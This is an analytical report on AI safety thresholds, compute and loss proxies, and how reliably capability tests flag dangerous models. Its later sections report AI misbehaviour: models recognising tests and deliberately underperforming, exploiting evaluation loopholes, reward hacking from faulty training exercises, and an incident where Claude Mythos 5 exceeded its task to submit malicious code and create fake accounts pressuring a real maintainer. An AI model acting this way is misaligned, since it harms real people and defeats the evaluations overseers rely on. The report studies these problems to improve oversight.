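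Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research are more similar than they look. Doubling the rate of progress for a year gives twelve extra months of ordinary progress. Multiplying it by five for three months also gives twelve, since each month adds four extra. Anterola and colleagues show that the two thresholds therefore require the same total gain if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same baseline.

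Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds differ in what counts as evidence. Anthropic's covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, whereas OpenAI's requires an acceleration that has already lasted for months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models", a day after saying that its newest released model did not appear to meet it. Expectations alone would not have satisfied OpenAI's wording.

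Anthropic had also made this threshold harder to meet between April and July. In the April text, the company compared progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In the July text, it added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help. A company may have good reasons for a change like this, but outsiders can judge them only if the old wording was exact enough to compare with the new.

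Most frameworks do not define their thresholds precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. On quantitative thresholds, eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. No company stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what chance of it would be acceptable.

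A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so immature science explains only part of the result. However, the study grades documents, not conduct, and it scored a since-replaced version of Anthropic's policy. A company could also score well with a precise threshold that is much too high. Still, numerical thresholds let outsiders see when a company weakens its commitments. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 dropped them. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

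### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two models released sixteen days apart in April 2026 show how the lack of a threshold can matter. Anterola and colleagues compare them on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. Each model made ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Two months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had each made ten attempts without finishing.

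Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that it solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, discovered a real software flaw by itself and produced five new exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it completed the attack in two of ten attempts. Both models averaged 22 steps. With so few attempts, the difference between six successes and two is not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the models had broadly similar ability on this test.

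OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High", introduced deployment safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published the results. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of "High", but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of the policy had described the harm and the capability of concern, including the discovery of chains of unknown flaws, but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either.

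Anthropic may still have taken precautions with Mythos Preview. Five days earlier, it had clarified that it remained free to take measures its policy did not require, such as pausing development. But when a precaution is voluntary, outsiders have no earlier promise to check it against, and the company can abandon it without breaking its word.

### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every company, though companies could adopt stricter ones. In cyber operations, a model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete the simulated attack at all within 100 million tokens. Both April models would have triggered this requirement. Higher levels would cover finding flaws independently and carrying out complete intrusions against hardened targets.

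A single lucky run can trigger the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose, although they meant to prevent this. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the type of interval they choose, Clopper–Pearson, one success is enough. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time would therefore have about a 40 per cent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. A regulator would have to fix the number of attempts, as they recommend, and should treat it as part of the threshold.

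For automated research, the floor is progress at five times the trend for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five. Anterola and colleagues admit that this measure is backward-looking, since a model can speed up research only after it exists.

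They propose no working floor for biological weapons because no single available test covers a whole attack, leaves room for models to improve and is trusted by several organisations.

One argument against uniform thresholds is that tests become too easy as models improve. The best models score about 93 per cent on Cybench, a well-known set of hacking problems, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. If a rule names a test, someone needs the authority to replace that test, which makes Anthropic's preference for arguments over fixed evaluations easier to understand. Another objection is that models with the same score can pose different dangers, depending on who has access to them and how well defenders use AI. Regulators can address much of this objection by keeping the trigger uniform and varying the required safeguards with the form of release.

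If a shared test fails to detect a dangerous model, every company that relies on it will miss the danger, whereas different tests might give somebody a warning. Companies may adopt stricter thresholds of their own, but competition discourages this. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

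These considerations favour a common floor for cyber operations, where a repeatable test exists and two leading companies have already responded differently to similar results. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, where the companies' language is already similar and Anthropic says of its own lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes it.

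## Can compute or training loss stand in for capability?

Good capability tests are slow and expensive, and companies can dispute what the results mean, so lawmakers have tended to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually changes with capability. The most common proxy is training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its first stage of training.

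### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins. For most language models, it is about six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model that uses 300 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. After the run, an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, without using the model.

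A compute threshold leaves much less to argue about than a capability test. Nobody has to decide how skilled the testers should be, or whether a novice got "meaningful" help. Two engineers with the same records should reach similar totals, and a small company can tell immediately that it is far below the threshold.

Compute also predicts performance well while the training method stays the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, at a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights, a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. But developers keep changing their training methods, and a compute threshold written into law does not change with them.

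### How better algorithms erode a compute threshold

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at 10^26 operations because it is worried about what models trained with that much compute can do. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later, or 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, and the law would not apply to it.

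Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but at this rate a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Anthropic has been asking for such a cut, from 10^26 to 10^25, since June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A law could instead divide the threshold by six every year, but that would write an uncertain estimate into the statute. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the threshold would be four times too low after two years. If it improved tenfold, the threshold would be nearly three times too high.

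Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to that post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

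That qualification matters for the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws. Anthropic's largest models may be enough to bring the company under a law that covers any company that has ever trained a model above the threshold. But if a law's duties apply only to the models above the threshold, most of what Anthropic released this year is exempt. A rival that matched Anthropic's efficiency without ever building a very large model would be exempt from both kinds of law.

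机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run exceeding 10^26, even if nothing limited the pace of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the developer's most important resource, because it needs a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. So the size of a single run has become a poor guide to capability, but a company's total compute still affects how fast it can improve its models. Some critics would rather limit that total.

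### Compute spent after training

A count of training operations also leaves out the compute that users use to get better performance by letting a model reason for longer, giving it tools and memory, or running it many times and keeping the best answer. Suppose a model finds a working software exploit in 2 per cent of attempts, and a program can check each attempt. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, with no extra training compute.

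Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model uses enough additional compute when answering. These figures are illustrative, but none of the compute thresholds Ansari reviews counts this additional compute. Ansari also cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified three other ways to build a frontier model below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after training.

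Counting the compute used to run a model would be much harder than counting the compute used to train it. Training is one long computation in a few places, while running a model involves enormous numbers of small requests, and monitoring them would intrude on customers' privacy. The total would also depend on the customer, so the same model could be below the threshold for one and above it for another. Ansari assesses twenty possible controls on models in use and finds that fifteen could build on technology that companies already sell. None would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

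### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3, one in two gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over text that was not in the training data.

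Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's loss tracks the main source of progress in AI. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. Pachocki thinks that training a better compressor produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mainly harness it. On this view, surprising new abilities come mostly from falling loss.

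Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which companies usually keep secret. They were measured on a fixed set of test data that OpenAI took from its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that these models gave to the correct token was 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, which is a probability of about 50 per cent on the same assumption, but writes that he does not know what those abilities will be.

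### Pachocki's proposal of common limits

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, and once developers reached it, they could go on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

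He did not say what the first limit should be. If it were 0.70, companies would have little time to agree on it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, a successor would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later. But the trend may be less steep than it looks, since OpenAI admits that it had little test data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is unlikely to explain the shape of the curve but does not rule it out.

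机器之心's account of the debate lists four advantages of loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, and it does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

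The early warning is vague, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A loss limit of 0.70 would therefore not correspond to any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. This may not bother people who mainly fear unforeseen abilities, but it will bother those who want evidence of a specific danger before they accept restrictions.

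A shared limit would also need a shared way of measuring. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 12 on the same sentence. If one splits the sentence into ten tokens and the other into fifteen, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, although they predicted it equally well. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Three OpenAI-linked commentators quickly replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would correct for the difference.

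Choosing the text on which to measure loss is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Companies could agree on a common set of texts, but someone would have to keep it secret from all of them, or it would end up in their training data.

### Kaplan's three objections

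Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 and Faisal report the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
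| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Ranking models by loss can still give the wrong order in 2026. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored slightly worse. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability rather than its maximum.

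His second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose a developer makes a model always give 7 per cent of its probability to a nonsense symbol. The probability of every real token then falls by 7 per cent, which raises the loss by about 0.07. A model with a loss of 0.69 would appear to be at 0.76, and the developer could reverse the change by deleting the symbol.

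An auditor would catch a trick that crude. Kaplan's examples include adding a second training objective and changing how quickly the weight updates shrink near the end of pretraining. These are harder to police because a developer might have honest reasons for them. They can raise the loss without weakening the finished model, and they lose the company almost no revenue because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it has. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its results on a known dataset.

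The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, and might move ordinary text prediction into that later stage to avoid the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a mistake in one exercise's rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. 机器之心 reports that the company has linked some of its recent incidents to faulty exercises.

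As evidence that stronger pretraining reduces misaligned behaviour, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the same later training. In automated audits, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the larger ones scored 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. The best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to show signs of knowing it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

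Pachocki has the opposite concern. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. Kaplan agrees that this is a real risk but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. Four audit scores are not enough to determine which danger is greater. The two proposals are also more similar than they seem, because Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan's first two objections mainly apply to a limit on loss alone.

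### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue if loss stopped falling. The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text newer than its training data, adjusting for differences in how the models divide words. Ivanov then used a linear equation to predict each reasoning model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the model's release date. The equation accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

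Among models with the same loss, newer ones scored higher, by 6.9 points for each year between their release dates. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed loss was therefore 52 per cent as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If this holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss alone could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A capability that would otherwise be two years away would then take almost four years, with a range of 2.7 to 5.7 years across the interval.

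Ivanov says it is far from certain that the result applies to closed models. The result could easily overstate the effect of a cap, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move staff and compute to the later stages. Those stages can improve quickly. In the Claude figures, Anthropic's score rose by 10.5 points at constant loss from June 2024 to February 2025, or nearly 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 16.6 for the whole frontier. The two indices may not have identical scales, and the first reasoning models may have brought one-time gains. Still, a cap at the then-current level of loss might hardly have slowed Anthropic during those eight months.

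But later training may produce smaller and smaller gains if the underlying model never improves. Nobody has tested this under a real cap. Ivanov also argues that halving the rate of progress would be better than nothing, and might even be the right amount.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model. As Faisal describes it, the plan has three parts: a general capability score such as the Epoch index, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's, so they could check models the public cannot use. Kaplan also supports a waiting period before a new frontier model helps with capability research.

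Anthropic already publishes figures relevant to the last of the three measurements. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

These measurements are much closer to the dangers people worry about, but they bring back the problems that proxies avoid. Evaluators cannot make most of them until a model has finished training. They also require judgement, since nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. A general index may miss a model that is dangerous in one field and ordinary in the rest. The measurements will inform a decision to slow down, but they will not require one until someone attaches thresholds and obligations to them.

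### Using a proxy to decide who must test

Developers will pass almost any fixed compute or loss threshold through ordinary progress, whether or not their models become dangerous. If passing it requires an expensive pause, people who doubt the danger have good reason to reject the rule, so it no longer works as a compromise.

A layered rule uses the proxy only to determine who must test their models, and bases any further obligations on the test results. This is close to Ansari's conclusion that compute thresholds remain useful as a "pre-screen" but are not enough alone. Developers who doubt that their models will have the capability then pay for safeguards only if a model proves to have it.

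Layering also lets lawmakers set the line much lower. Take the costs from the earlier example, 50 for safeguards and 1 for testing, and suppose that a low line covers forty models, five of which have the dangerous capability. If crossing the line triggered the safeguards directly, developers would spend 2,000, including 1,750 on harmless models. If it triggered only tests, and the tests were accurate, they would spend 40 on testing and 250 on safeguards. Each harmless model above the line would then cost them 1 instead of 50. Missing a dangerous model would be as bad as before, because nobody tests models below the line, so the line should be low enough to allow for several years of improvement in algorithms.

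The measures also become available at different times, and a rule could use them in that order. Developers know their planned compute before training starts, so the rule could require those above a threshold to notify the regulator and prepare their tests. Loss is known when pretraining ends, and an unusually large fall could trigger closer monitoring during reinforcement learning. Capability tests on the finished model would then determine the safeguards. o3 was more capable than GPT-4o but had nearly the same loss, so developers would also have to repeat the tests after major new training, even if compute and loss had changed little. They should also repeat them when a model gets better tools or much more time to reason.

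A small company can fine-tune a downloaded model with very little compute, and the result would still fall outside the law unless the law also counted the operations used to train the original. A layered rule also depends heavily on its tests. In the example, it saves money only if the tests can distinguish the five dangerous models from the thirty-five harmless ones.

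## How reliably can tests show that a threshold has been crossed?

A rule that reserves its expensive obligations for dangerous models needs tests that can identify those models. Capability evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. A model that completes a simulated cyberattack has demonstrated the ability, but one that fails might succeed with different instructions, other tools or more attempts. The less often a test misses dangerous models, the more reassuring a model's failure on it is.

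### What passing a test is worth

A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and misses 20. It clears 810 of the 900 harmless models and wrongly flags the other 90. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 (2.4 per cent) are dangerous. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 (47 per cent) are dangerous, so a flagged model is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous, even though the test gives the right answer for 89 per cent of all models.

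Nobody knows the real values. To measure sensitivity directly, evaluators would need models they already knew to be dangerous. The base rate, the share of models that are dangerous, is a matter of judgement and should rise as models improve. The table keeps specificity at 90 per cent and varies sensitivity and the base rate.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
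|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 18% | 89% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

A developer that runs the same test on each new generation of models therefore gets less reassurance from each successive pass. A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. In the original example, only 0.5 per cent of the models that passed two such tests would be dangerous. But the second test adds almost nothing if both tests miss a dangerous model for the same reason.

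### Weak elicitation, few attempts and saturated tests

Evaluators underestimate a model if they do elicitation, the work of getting its best performance, badly. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. If this loose figure is even roughly right, an outside evaluator on an ordinary budget could badly underestimate what a model can do inside the company.

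Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability when testers run only a few attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each failed all ten attempts to take over the simulated corporate network. A model that succeeded on one attempt in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Testers would need to see 299 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a model's true success rate is below 1 per cent.

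A saturated test, one that the best models nearly always pass, shows that they are capable but not how capable. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working hours, that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide partly because METR has few very long tasks, and people have often guessed how long those take instead of timing them. If a law had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached it.

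Once their tests are saturated, companies tend to ask their staff how much a model helps them. According to a comment quoted by wunan on LessWrong, Anthropic described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation for one model. The median estimate among that model's heaviest users was that it doubled their productivity. Such self-reports are poor evidence. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI on each. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

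In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, and cited a staff survey as support. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations supported it and no one had publicly reported such automation.

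### Uplift studies and the gap between tests and harm

Even an accurate test score may not measure what people fear. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. But in Active Site's laboratory trial that year, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

Uplift studies measure what people achieve with a model. Active Site's is the most realistic so far, but it is too small to show whether AI helps novices. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have cut a novice's chances by nearly four-fifths or almost tripled them. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have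 had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect. Active Site would have needed more than 600 volunteers for an 80 per cent chance.

AI may have helped a little, since the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

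Anthropic's trials scored written laboratory protocols instead of laboratory work, and showed a nearly twofold uplift for Opus 4.5. Such trials are quicker and safer than laboratory trials, but a language model should help most with writing a plan, so the uplift on paper may be larger than the uplift for a whole attack. The two sets of trials used different models and participants, and neither is strong evidence about the models of late 2026.

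Cyber tests have a similar gap. Anterola and colleagues caution that success on the simulated network does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. To make results comparable, the test gives every model the same way into the network. A real attacker would have to find a way in, perhaps by tricking an employee or exploiting an unpatched flaw.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that exploits a loophole may score above its real ability and cause a false alarm, while a model that deliberately does badly because it recognises a test would cause a missed alarm. Companies look for such underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on awareness and deliberate underperformance in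 its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the example, if half of the dangerous models that the test would normally catch hid their ability, its sensitivity would fall from 80 to 40 per cent, and the chance that a model that passed was dangerous would rise from 2.4 to 6.9 per cent.

Researchers got some evidence about how models behave when they believe a situation is simulated from an accident in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious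 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So a mistaken belief that its targets were simulated may not fully explain its conduct.

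Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Better training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved well because they thought someone was watching. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). To find out, evaluators would have to compare the models in situations that none of them takes for a test, and such situations become harder to build as models get better at recognizing tests.

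Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because a merely cautious model would behave the same way as a safe one. The replay tested models' tendencies rather than the capabilities that most triggers depend on, but capability tests also rely on the model's cooperation.

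### The "cannot rule out" standard

A model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it is safe, so developers often report that they "cannot rule out" a capability. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing had neither established nor ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

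The choice of standard can by itself decide whether obligations begin. Active Site's figures illustrate this for a hypothetical rule that applies when AI doubles a novice's chance of success. Its best single estimate of the uplift is about 0.8, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.8. The obligations would not begin if the regulator went by the best estimate or had to prove that the uplift is at least two. They would begin if the developer had to prove that the uplift is less than two, because the interval extends above two.

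The standard also affects whether a developer benefits from careless testing. A small, badly run trial will rarely prove that a model is dangerous, so it protects the developer when someone else has to prove the danger. If the developer has to rule the danger out, the same trial leaves it paying for safeguards that a better trial might let it drop. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, who know most about their models and can best afford to test them.

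People who doubt the danger can fairly object that no finite number of tests can rule out a capability completely, so a loosely worded standard could impose obligations on every model that nobody has studied well. They agreed to obligations for dangerous models, but poor evidence alone could trigger them. A rule can limit this problem by stating how large an effect the developer must exclude and with what confidence. "Less than a twofold uplift, with 95 per cent confidence" is a demanding requirement, but a developer can calculate how many volunteers a trial would need and decide whether it would cost less than the safeguards.

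### Has AI sped up AI research?

The evidence is hardest to interpret for triggers based on automated AI research, where the threshold is a rate of progress. Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of that rate. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to other inputs such as compute (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company was less certain in a confidential version of the report. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the confidential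 figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published a wider study on the same day, 5 November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main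 public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends a good deal on how one analyses the index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| The index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 |

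METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR's best estimate is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, so this evidence can't show whether the company has crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that it had. That week, Anthropic had written in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and later in November it declared that the threshold had been met.

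The cause is as uncertain as the rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Four-fifths of a doubling is a speed-up of only 1.8, so Anthropic would still be below the threshold if the whole twofold increase had to come from AI, though 80 per cent would be enough if AI only had to be a plausible main cause. The baseline matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models, a new kind of model, which does not show that AI had automated any research.

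Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

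Both of Google DeepMind's statements could be true. If each further improvement is harder to find, AI might do much of the work while the overall rate of progress stays steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains that came after the October report. The two companies may also differ. But Google DeepMind's threshold requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The October report suggests that progress had not met that threshold, the November remark suggests that it might have, and an outsider can't tell which account a regulator should believe.

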